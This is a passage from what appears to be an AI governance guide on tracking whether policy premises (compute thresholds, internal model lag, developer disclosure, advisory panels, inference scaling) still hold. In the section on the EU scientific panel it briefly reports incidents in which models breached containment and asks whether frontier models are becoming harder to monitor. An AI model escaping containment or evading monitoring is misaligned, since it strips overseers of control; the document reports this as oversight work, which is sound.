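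A shorter delay can still hide a lot, because progress has become faster. If a laboratory's internal models follow the public trend, the time horizon of its best internal model exceeds that of its best public one by a factor of 2^(s/d), where d is the doubling time:

| Months kept internal | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
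| 10 | 2.7 times | 6.9 times |

At METR's latest doubling time, five months of secrecy hides about as much progress as ten months did at the earlier one. The longest time horizon METR had measured for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours, so a model four months ahead could have a horizon of about 58 hours. A laboratory may therefore already have a model that disproves the premise that no AI can succeed at a 40-hour task half the time.

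### What developers disclose about training

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed 13 companies, each on its flagship model, against 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, compute and training methods), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

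The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The fall overstates how much more secretive companies became, because 55 of the indicators were new, the team made others stricter, and some low-scoring companies were in the index for the first time. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost two points and Anthropic five, but OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. Some companies did withdraw information. For example, AI21 Labs reported its training compute as 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

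Training data and compute were among the areas where companies disclosed least. Companies met an average of 15% of the indicators on the properties of their data and 26% of those on compute. IBM and Writer met every compute indicator, but the other 11 companies averaged 12%, and OpenAI and Anthropic met none. Wan and colleagues add that developers were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most compute.

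A governance researcher should look first at the indicator on training stages, because a list of stages would show whether a developer had added a new kind of training. Only about half the companies disclosed their stages and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

The index is itself getting old, since it covers flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, and no 2026 edition has appeared. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

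### Why developers keep their methods secret

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A training method can take years of failed experiments to develop, and a rival who reads a description of it can skip them. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Noam Brown compares OpenAI's decision to hide o1's chain of thought with the decision not to share a leading model's weights. The interviewer notes that OpenAI had openly given competition as one of its reasons.

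Laboratories also keep secrets for security reasons. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and that keeping a model's capabilities secret gives some protection. It compares disclosing a dangerous capability to reporting a software flaw, where the finder may reasonably wait before making it public.

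Wan and colleagues add a less noble reason, which is that lawsuits over copyright discourage companies from describing their training data.

These reasons justify secrecy about recipes much better than secrecy about totals. A rival learns little from knowing that reinforcement learning took more than a fifth of a model's training compute, but that fact would settle a premise in many governance papers. IBM's score shows that a company can publish far more, although IBM has less to lose because it doesn't compete for the most capable model. A researcher who writes to a developer should therefore ask for the least detailed fact that would settle the premise. Developers are more likely to answer a yes-or-no question about a share of compute than a request for the training method.

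### Whether the gap is widening

In a post with Anders, Buck guesses that working at a leading AI company would help him about as much as seeing all the semi-public information from 2.5 months in the future. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. Insiders mostly learn their own company's secrets, and they can be wrong about the rest of the field. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 model surprised staff at American laboratories. The post also argues that competition now forces companies to release models soon after they finish testing them.

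This estimate is probably too low for most governance researchers. Buck often talks to laboratory staff and hears industry rumours, whereas an analyst in a ministry may depend on published papers. The estimate also concerns information useful for making AI safe. The post treats most secrets about algorithms as unimportant for that purpose, but some of them matter a great deal for a compute threshold. For example, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws show how to divide compute between a larger model and more data.

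Delaney and Acharya argued in August 2025 that the gap between companies' internal and public models could widen. OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it did not plan to release the model for months. Delaney and Acharya expected the incentive to withhold models to grow as AI became better at research, since a company would not want to sell its rivals a tool that speeds up their work. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its own private data, that only its staff could use.

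Evidence since then suggests that release has become faster. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the "agentic era", compared with every 120 days in the preceding "reasoning era". But companies still restrict some models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users in November 2026.

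But a model can be restricted without being secret. Buck and Anders note that Anthropic began using Mythos internally and published test results a month later, when it had no plans to release the model. Governance researchers could use those results immediately, so they should measure s up to the first reliable public evidence, which may come well before a release or without one.

Cloutier and colleagues also measured how long open models take to match closed ones. They compared models within three eras, using different benchmarks for each, and found that the time roughly halved from one era to the next. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in March 2023, and an open model matched it in July 2024, nearly 17 months later. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

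The halving pattern is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only three eras, and the third figure depends on which model is used as the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the article's own tests, and open models took six months to match it, about 30% less time than in the previous era. The times are also measured from release, so they leave out any period when a laboratory kept its work secret. Counted from November 2023, open models took about 18 months to match OpenAI's work on reasoning.

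For now, about four months is a reasonable allowance for the secret period, but the register should include a signpost that shows when to change it. Buck and Anders expect the trend towards quick release to reverse if one company gets well ahead, for instance because its AI speeds up its research, since that company would feel less pressure to release its best models. A register owner could watch the average interval between major releases, or whether companies still publish test results for models they use only internally. If the interval rises back above 120 days, the owner should lengthen the allowance.

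### Reading indirect evidence

Outsiders can sometimes infer what a developer has not disclosed, for example from a model's speed. The chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token, which limits how quickly a large model can answer a single user. Eight Nvidia H100 chips can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If a model stores each parameter in one byte and generates 200 tokens a second for a single user on such a machine, it can have at most about 135 billion active parameters (27 trillion ÷ 200).

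Outsiders seldom know what hardware a model runs on. Developers can also have a small model draft several tokens for a larger one to check at once, which makes the larger model seem faster than this limit allows. A model's speed is therefore reason to investigate a premise, but not enough to overturn it. Hyperdimensional inferred from o1-mini's speed that the model was quite small, perhaps small enough to run on a home computer, but presented this only as a suspicion.

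Price is harder to interpret. A low price suggests that a model is cheap to run, but the developer may be selling at a loss to win customers. A high price may only mean that the model has no close competitor.

Company filings are better evidence, because a company that misleads investors risks legal penalties. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, had to disclose their spending on computing power when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used these filings to estimate what share of each company's spending on research computing went to the final training runs of released models. They took total spending from the filings, estimated the cost of each final run from its compute and likely chip rental prices, and divided the cost of the final runs by the total. They matched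 each period of spending to models released about three months later, because a company pays for training before it releases the model.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

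OpenAI's figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, not a filing. At all three companies, most of the money went into experiments, synthetic data and other work that a threshold on a single model's training doesn't measure. The exact shares are uncertain. One MiniMax video model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving out its model family lowers the share MiniMax spent on final training runs to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The shares of computing operations may also differ from these shares of spending, because experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs.

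The finding weakens the premise that the cost of a final training run shows how much a newcomer would have to spend. A company that learns from the leaders which ideas work could skip much of the experimentation, though three companies are too few to show that this happens. Denain and Wu expect more filings if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. A register owner can make each new filing a trigger for review.

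Research papers and hiring can reveal a laboratory's direction before a product does. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published work on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired Brown, who was known for game-playing AI that performed better when it thought longer. By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on inference compute. These clues are easy to pick out in hindsight, and laboratories publish and hire in many directions that never lead to a product.

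A replication shows that a method works, but not that the original developer used it. This is usually enough to test a governance premise. If a proposal assumes that only a company with a huge budget can build a reasoning model, one cheap published recipe refutes that assumption, even if OpenAI used a different method. Hyperdimensional predicted that a Chinese company would produce a similar model within a few months of o1, and DeepSeek did so in four.

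Developers of open models usually don't disclose all their methods. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Some developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Buck and Anders warn that a distilled model can be nearly as capable as the leading models while its developer's methods are further behind.

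AI agents can help to search for this information, but they have been weakest on data, compute and methods, the topics that matter most here. Wan and colleagues had both an agent and their own staff look for disclosures by six companies. On average, the agent found information the staff had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators for each company, and missed information on eight. It added almost nothing on data, compute and methods because those facts were deep inside a few long documents. Newer agents are probably better, but a researcher should still read the model's technical report.

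### What disclosure laws provide

The most relevant disclosure rules are in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and training compute. But they give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and the authorities must protect trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training data, which a researcher can use to check a premise about data. For methods, the researcher has to ask officials and may get only a general answer.

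American state laws focus on risk. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026). California's SB 53 already requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. According to Buck and Anders, SB 53 also requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks of models they use internally. This could shorten the lag for officials, since it covers models before release, but it helps outside researchers much less because they don't receive the reports.

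Neither state law makes a developer explain to the public how it trained a model. The published documents are still useful for checking premises about capability. When OpenAI released o1, for example, it rated the model's biological weapons risk as moderate, meaning that the model might give an expert some real help. A reader could learn from this rating that a capability had changed without knowing why.

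Researchers should compare each new version of a company's framework or safety report with the previous one. If the company adds a test or safeguard, it may have seen something new internally, though it may also be responding to a law. The register should record the change as a reason to check the related premises early.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside the laboratories. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes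 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators can see information that outside estimates can't reveal, so their reports may become the best source on premises about internal models. The reports are less likely to explain training methods, which a company has the strongest reason to redact. The public may get a conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, as with METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A governance researcher usually needs only the conclusion, but has to trust the evaluator's judgement because outsiders can't check the evidence.

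The agreed scope of an evaluation limits what its report can show. If an evaluator's task is to test a company's monitoring system, a report that doesn't mention training methods is no evidence that those methods have stayed the same. Before citing a report, a researcher should note what the evaluators could examine, whether the company redacted or delayed anything, and when the evaluators' access ended. A report published in December on work done in August doesn't cover the four months in between.

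Researchers can also try to influence which questions evaluators ask. An evaluator who already has access could answer a narrow question, such as whether post-training took more than half of a model's compute, and the company might allow a one-word answer. If several governance groups agreed on a short list of premises to check this way, evaluators would have a reason to ask about them at every company.

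### Writing "unknown since" into a premise

An entry needs the label "unknown since", followed by a date, when public evidence supports its premise up to that date and nobody outside the laboratories can check it afterwards. This label differs from "failed", which requires evidence against the premise, and from "unproven", which describes a premise that never had good support.

A typical claim from a 2024 paper might be "post-training uses a negligible share of compute". A better version would be "In the large models that Heim and Koessler knew of in August 2024, fine-tuning used no more than about 14% as much compute as pretraining. The ratio is unknown for OpenAI's best models since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1 without training figures." The rewritten claim names the evidence and the developer, so a reader can see which information is missing.

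Three premises show how the date works:

| Premise | Latest public support | Status in December 2026 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leading model uses more than 15% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining | Heim and Koessler's figures, August 2024 | Probably failed: xAI reportedly used about equal amounts for Grok 4 | Confirmed figures from xAI |
| The model with the highest ECI score used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run | GPT-5, narrowly, on a speculative estimate | Unknown since August 2025 | A compute figure for the current leader |
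| Final training runs take less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending | Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 | Unknown since the end of 2024 | A stock market filing by OpenAI |

The first premise went from unknown to probably failed because of one developer. One exception is enough to disprove a claim about every leading model, so a researcher should keep checking the less secretive companies even if the main one discloses nothing.

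Confidence should fall as the unknown period gets longer. If the owner thinks a premise has a probability p of failing each year, the chance that it still holds after t years without evidence is:

C = C₀ × (1 − p)^t

C₀ is the confidence on the date of the last evidence. Suppose the owner was 90% sure of a premise in August 2025 and estimates a 20% chance each year that it will fail. By December 2026, 16 months later, confidence should have fallen to about 67% (0.9 × 0.8^1.33). The yearly chance is a judgement, and a widely discussed shift in training methods would be a reason to raise it. Even a rough estimate is better than leaving the entry at 90% because no contrary evidence has appeared.

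The entry also needs a provisional rule for what the proposal should do while the answer is unknown, based on the consequences of each possible mistake. If a regulator counts post-training compute and it turns out to be tiny, developers will have kept some unnecessary records. If the regulator leaves it out and it turns out to be half the total, a model with nearly twice the threshold's compute could escape the rule. Counting post-training compute is therefore safer until somebody publishes the figures.

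### Mistakes in dealing with secrecy

Rumours can be an early sign that a premise is outdated, but they are weak evidence. The initial reports about Q* in November 2023 were the first sign of reasoning models, but they also linked Q* to a threat to humanity and to Altman's dismissal, based on a letter that Reuters had not seen. Researchers can record a leak in the register, with its date and origin, as a reason to check a premise, but they shouldn't change the premise's status until there is a second source. If several papers cite the same rumour, the researcher should trace it back, because they may all depend on one anonymous person.

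The opposite error is to assume that a secretive company must be hiding a breakthrough. Laboratories also keep disappointing results secret. Buck and Anders believe that OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. Secrecy can therefore hide evidence that a premise is safer than it looks. An owner who treats every undisclosed figure as a threat to the premise should be able to name a disclosure that would restore confidence in it, because otherwise the entry records a suspicion that no evidence could change.

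An owner who writes "unknown" at every check may also stop looking, and so miss a later filing or evaluator's report that contains the answer. Each unknown entry should therefore name the next document likely to help and the month it is due. If the entry is still unchanged after that month, either the document didn't appear or nobody read it.

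## Using standing technical advisers

A register owner without a technical background will eventually get a result they can't interpret. A standing technical adviser is someone who understands how developers build AI and advises on a proposal from its first draft to its end date. An ordinary peer reviewer reads the text once, often after its structure is fixed, and has no duty to revisit it if the technology changes a month later.

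### What a standing adviser adds

An adviser who reviews a draft can catch a premise that is already false. For example, somebody who works with frontier models could have pointed out in a short phone call that the first version of the biology claim for the senators' framework was already false.

Later, the adviser says whether a signpost has been reached. Suppose the signpost is "a public model has a time horizon of 24 hours". METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 had such a wide confidence interval that an owner could have argued either way. An adviser who knew how few long tasks METR had at the time would have said "not yet" and asked for another check when METR added harder tasks.

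An adviser's hardest task is working out what a new result means for a particular proposal. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year. They added that this and similar gains had come largely without larger training runs, and that this had important implications for governance. An adviser on a compute threshold has to spell out those implications. If scores rise while training compute stays level, models below the threshold will gain abilities that only models above it had when legislators chose the number. The adviser should then name the clause that relies on the old relationship between compute and ability, and estimate how long the proposal's author has to change it.

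### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members to renewable two-year terms in June 2026, after an open call.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand information, test the model and classify it as having systemic risk, even if its developer trained it with less than 10^25 FLOP.

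This makes the panel a partial safeguard for the compute premise. If the panel suspected that a model apparently below the threshold, such as Qwen3-235B, was as capable as those above it, it could issue an alert. But an alert applies to only one model and leaves the threshold unchanged. The panel can also advise on how to classify models, which seems the natural way to tell the Commission that the threshold is out of date. The panel has started with other subjects. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons-related risks and loss of control.

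The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets a demanding procedure. An alert needs a majority of the members, or 31 votes on a full panel. To get information from a developer, the member in charge of a task needs the support of 20 members, and the AI Office can still refuse. If it agrees, only that member and the task's contributors, normally two, may see the data. Most members voting on an alert may therefore have to trust three colleagues about the evidence.

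The panel provides the best evidence so far that standing advice changes documents. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. By late November it had contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject at the special meeting, so it may have contributed the question, but neither account identifies who contributed which questions.

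These questions have legal force behind them and took less than seven weeks, but a list of questions is much less than a revised law. The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account of the November meeting.

### International scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel advise every government at once. They differ mainly in how much control governments have over them.

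Governments that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. The report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes the panel's role as technical feedback only. A governance team can copy this arrangement by letting its funders comment on a draft without giving them a veto.

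The first edition came out in January 2025, when reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain. By the time the first update appeared on 15 October, developers of all the major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. An author still relying on the January edition by then would have been more than eight months behind on the change that mattered most for compute thresholds. A second update followed in November and the next full edition in February 2026.

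The UN panel is newer. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General recommended. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* gives their term as three years. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must report every year, may publish briefs on particular subjects, and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

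The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a faster schedule, in which each working group would publish a report, an update six months later, and extra reports on urgent topics. At METR's latest doubling time, the tasks AI can complete become about ten times longer between yearly reports, but only about three times longer between six-monthly ones.

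| Body | Who chooses the experts | How often it reports | Known effect on a policy document |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | As tasks arise; alerts at any time | Questions in the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel | Yearly, with two updates in late 2025 | None documented |
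| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Yearly, with optional briefs | None documented |

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel recommends policies, so neither will identify clauses in a proposal that no longer work. They are more useful as a baseline from a known date. An adviser can check a proposal's premises against each new edition.

### Advisers inside governments and research institutes

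Technical staff inside a government can answer a question much faster than a panel. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. National institutes do similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs researchers who test advanced models, sometimes before release. These staff may know a great deal about a premise, but as civil servants they have limited freedom to criticise their government's proposals in public.

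Fellowships place technologists closer to the drafting of legislation. In the United States, TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service have placed people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a broader program since the 1970s. A fellow may read a bill before anyone outside the office does, when a bad premise is easiest to fix. But fellows usually leave after a year or two, and someone else then has to monitor the signposts. Their influence is also hard to trace, because a bill carries its sponsor's name and the office rarely publishes earlier drafts.

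A research institute can hire its own machine-learning specialist or pay one for regular briefings. A two-hour briefing every quarter is probably the cheapest useful arrangement for a small team. Nobody seems to have compared proposals written with and without this kind of help, so the case for it rests on reasoning and individual examples.

### Choosing advisers

Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said that experts in fields such as biology or cybersecurity are scarce, and that those who also understand AI development are scarcer still. They thought meaningful risk estimates need both kinds of knowledge. A virologist can judge whether an answer would help someone grow a virus, but may not realise that the model would do better with more inference compute. A machine-learning engineer would probably know about the effect of compute but be unable to judge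 the answer.

Few people have both kinds of knowledge, so a team can draw on several people. One generalist could check most of the example register, including the entries on compute, the number of models and task length. The entries on weapons-related biology need a biosecurity specialist and a model evaluator working together. A rotating panel covers more subjects than a generalist, but its members forget why the author worded a premise a certain way, so at least one person should stay throughout.

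Workshop participants also discussed two substitutes. Skilled general forecasters may match specialists on some questions, though participants doubted this for very technical ones. Language models are cheap and available, but using them to estimate the risks of language models is circular. Their training data also ends on a certain date, so a model that doesn't search for newer evidence may confirm the outdated premise the researcher is trying to find.

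Practising researchers know current methods but usually have an employer with an interest in the answer. Former laboratory staff can speak more freely, but if insiders are only about two and a half months ahead of the public, as Buck guesses, their inside knowledge soon loses its value. Their general sense of how laboratories make decisions ages more slowly. The EU regulation bars panel members from working for an AI provider during their term but not before it, and the European Commission lists Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, as a member.

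Payment affects which work gets done. The EU pays panel members as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks that the AI Office requests, so a member who prepares an alert on their own initiative, which is the task closest to watching a signpost, does it unpaid. A team with a small budget should instead pay first for a short monthly note on the register, because advisers will often comment on an interesting draft for free but are less likely to keep checking a dull list.

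Access to confidential information also restricts what an adviser can say. Workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its exact values. An adviser could similarly say that a premise depends on the share of compute going to post-training without revealing any company's share. Most teams also need one adviser without confidential access, who can publish the reasons for a judgement.

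### Questions for each load-bearing premise

An adviser who receives a whole proposal and a request for comments will probably discuss whatever interests them. Specific questions produce answers that the owner can put in the register:

1. Is the premise true today, exactly as worded? What is your best evidence, and what date does the data describe?
2. Which current method of building or running AI does it depend on? Has any leading developer changed that method in the past year?
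3. What result would convince you that it has failed, and would our signpost detect that result?
4. How could it fail while every figure we watch stays normal?
5. How likely is it to hold until the end date, as a percentage?
6. Which other premises in the register would probably fail at the same time?
7. If it failed tomorrow, which clause would stop working, and what is the smallest change that would repair it?
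8. Which well-informed person would disagree with you, and why?
9. When did you last do this kind of technical work yourself, and which questions should go to somebody else?
10. Do you, your employer or your funder have a stake in the answer, and are there subjects you cannot discuss?

A generalist asked about the biology premise (entry A1 in the example register) might answer that it is weak and that A3, on the number of models, also needs attention. They might add that only a biosecurity tester can say whether any model below 10^26 FLOP reaches the danger score. The owner could start arranging that test the same day.

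Advisers should answer separately and in writing before they discuss anything, because otherwise the others tend to adopt the most senior person's opinion. The register should keep each percentage with its author and date. If the advisers give 90%, 85% and 30%, recording only the average of 68% would lose the most useful information, which is that one of them knows or believes something the others don't.

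### How advice goes wrong

An adviser's own knowledge can go out of date, and a confident manner makes this hard to notice. The usual sign is that all their examples come from the same period, often the last time they trained a model themselves. The percentages from the question list provide a better test. Once each premise has held or failed, the owner can calculate a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the adviser's probability and o is 1 if the premise held and 0 if it failed. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an adviser who scores higher than that over a dozen or more premises is probably adding little.

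Ties to laboratories are harder to judge because the people who know most about AI development have usually worked with developers. The workshop's participants thought an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. The EU regulation bans jobs and contracts that could compromise a member's independence. It is less clear whether this rules out someone whose employer tests models under an agreement with a developer, as METR and Apollo Research do.

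Public declarations help outsiders to judge such cases, and the regulation requires them. The UN also requires its panel members to disclose their interests, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no individual declarations in the panel's report or in the documents on its organisation. The report named the panel's funders but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. Part of the cause may be that the panel's founding resolution did not set out how its rules of procedure would be decided (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*).

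Separating support from audit also matters within a small team. An adviser who helped to write a premise has to admit a mistake to declare it false, so somebody else should decide whether it still holds. Two advisers can do this by checking each other's premises.

Confidentiality can prevent an adviser from correcting a premise they know is false. Members of the EU panel sign confidentiality declarations, and the Commission can dismiss them for a breach. For example, a member who learned from a developer's reply that post-training used half of a model's compute could not tell a research institute they also advised. A sign of this problem is an adviser who speaks freely about AI in general but becomes vague about one company. It is best to agree at the start which subjects the adviser will not discuss, because an adviser who first declines to discuss a subject in the week of a new discovery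 may reveal the discovery. The workshop suggested legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith, and a neutral body to collect information that companies hesitate to give to regulators, as NASA does for aviation safety.

Panels can also take too long to set up. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August, during the year before it gained full powers to investigate. The Commission had opened the search for members only in June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, European Commission, 2025) and did not appoint them until June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those 12 months.

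Voting rules add further delay. A majority vote makes sense for an alert that could impose duties on a company. Asking an owner to recheck a register entry harms nobody, so any single adviser should be able to do it, and the group can decide later how to respond. If an adviser's latest note is older than the review interval for a premise, the arrangement is too slow for that premise.

Blind spots that advisers share are the hardest failure to detect, because the advisers' agreement looks like confirmation. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity at Cambridge, five members of the EU panel, including its chair, are current or former members of a single research centre. One of them, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, also co-authored the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues. The field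 is small and the overlap is no sign of bad faith, but it means that reports from these circles are not independent evidence.

Suppose each of three advisers has a 30% chance of failing to notice that a premise is no longer true. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If two-thirds of each adviser's mistakes come from a belief that all three share, all three will miss it about 20% of the time, so the second and third advisers add much less protection than they would if their mistakes were independent.

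Pressure to agree makes the problem worse. Workshop participants liked the idea of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines separate models into one assessment. But they noted that the IPCC's need for consensus exposes it to political pressure, and that it has historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel's preliminary report presents a smooth consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point".

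If every adviser cites the same few papers and gives nearly the same percentage, the team should recruit its next adviser from outside their circle. For a compute threshold, that might be an engineer who trains small models on a tight budget and so has the most practical reason to know how much a developer can do below the threshold.

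## Testing a proposal against other ways AI could develop

A technical adviser can judge whether a premise is true today, but a proposal may have to work for five years or more. In a stress test, the team supposes that developers now build AI differently and works out what each part of the proposal would then achieve. The team can do this before any premise has failed, while the text is still easy to change.

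### The procedure

Government planners use the same technique, sometimes called wind-tunnelling. In *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK's Government Office for Science describes a two-hour workshop. Participants receive a one-page summary of each scenario and split into one group per scenario. Each group imagines that its scenario has come true, decides whether each policy option is robust, redundant or in need of modification, and explains why. Participants must not change the scenario to make a policy work better. The office ran such a workshop on environmental monitoring, using four scenarios for the future of wireless technology.

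The office's blank template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), replaces the label "redundant" with "will not work". The second label is more useful for AI proposals, because a measure that will not work leaves the problem in place and may persuade officials that they have dealt with it. A redundant measure does little harm, since its problem has gone away.

For an AI proposal, the procedure has five steps:

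1. Choose a few alternative training paradigms, including at least one that the team thinks unlikely.
2. State where the extra capability comes from in each, and what stays the same.
3. Write down the purpose of every provision, with its premises from the register.
4. Run every provision through every alternative. Mark it holding if it would still achieve its purpose as written, weakened if it would miss some of the cases it was written for, and failing if it would miss most of them or the most dangerous ones.
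5. For each weakened or failing mark, ask what would repair the provision and what the repair assumes.

The wording of an alternative matters as much as the wording of a premise, because researchers can't test a provision against something as vague as "AI becomes more efficient". A usable version would be "the compute used to pretrain the best models stays level for three years, while people use 100 times more inference compute on hard tasks".

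New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) adds that the test should identify outside events that would trigger a change of policy. These events can go straight into the register as signposts. *The Futures Toolkit* calls a single workshop "rough and ready", so a complicated policy may need several rounds.

### Where the extra compute goes

Ord's work on inference scaling is close to a full stress test of compute governance. He started from OpenAI's o1 and reports that larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains, and asked how existing governance ideas would fare if most additional compute went into inference. The answer depends on whether developers use that compute to run models for customers or to train the next model.

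If the best models stay at about the level of GPT-4 and developers use 100 times more compute to run them, the chips that trained a model can run only a hundredth as many copies. The model then does less on its first day and costs more to run. The first AI able to do a whole human job might cost more than the human, which would give officials and safety researchers time to study it before it changed the economy.

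If inference makes up most of the total cost of training and running a model, stealing the weights becomes less attractive, because a thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. Open-weight models become somewhat less appealing and somewhat less dangerous for the same reason.

Training benefits from having the chips close together, but a company can run inference, which means using a trained model to answer customers' questions, from many smaller data centres. A government that watches only the largest sites will therefore lose track of some frontier models. Ord also expects chip export controls and know-your-customer rules, which make compute providers identify their customers, to work less well because more companies can supply the compute.

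For compute thresholds, Ord offers a rule of thumb that counts everything in powers of ten:

effective compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 720 times as much inference compute to match one trained with 10^26 (2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.86, and 10^2.86 ≈ 720). The evidence behind the 0.7 is consistent with values from 0.5 to 1, so the multiple could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000. In Ord's example, a 10^24 model reaches the level of a 10^27 model, which is slightly higher than the 6 × 10^26 or so that his rule gives.

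Whether anyone would pay for so much inference depends on how many questions they want answered. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. An answer 100,000 times longer has 10^8 tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the training data. That is cheap for someone who wants one answer about a weapon, but a company with billions of questions could not afford it. The main obstacle for the weapon maker is that the gains often level off before answers get that long.

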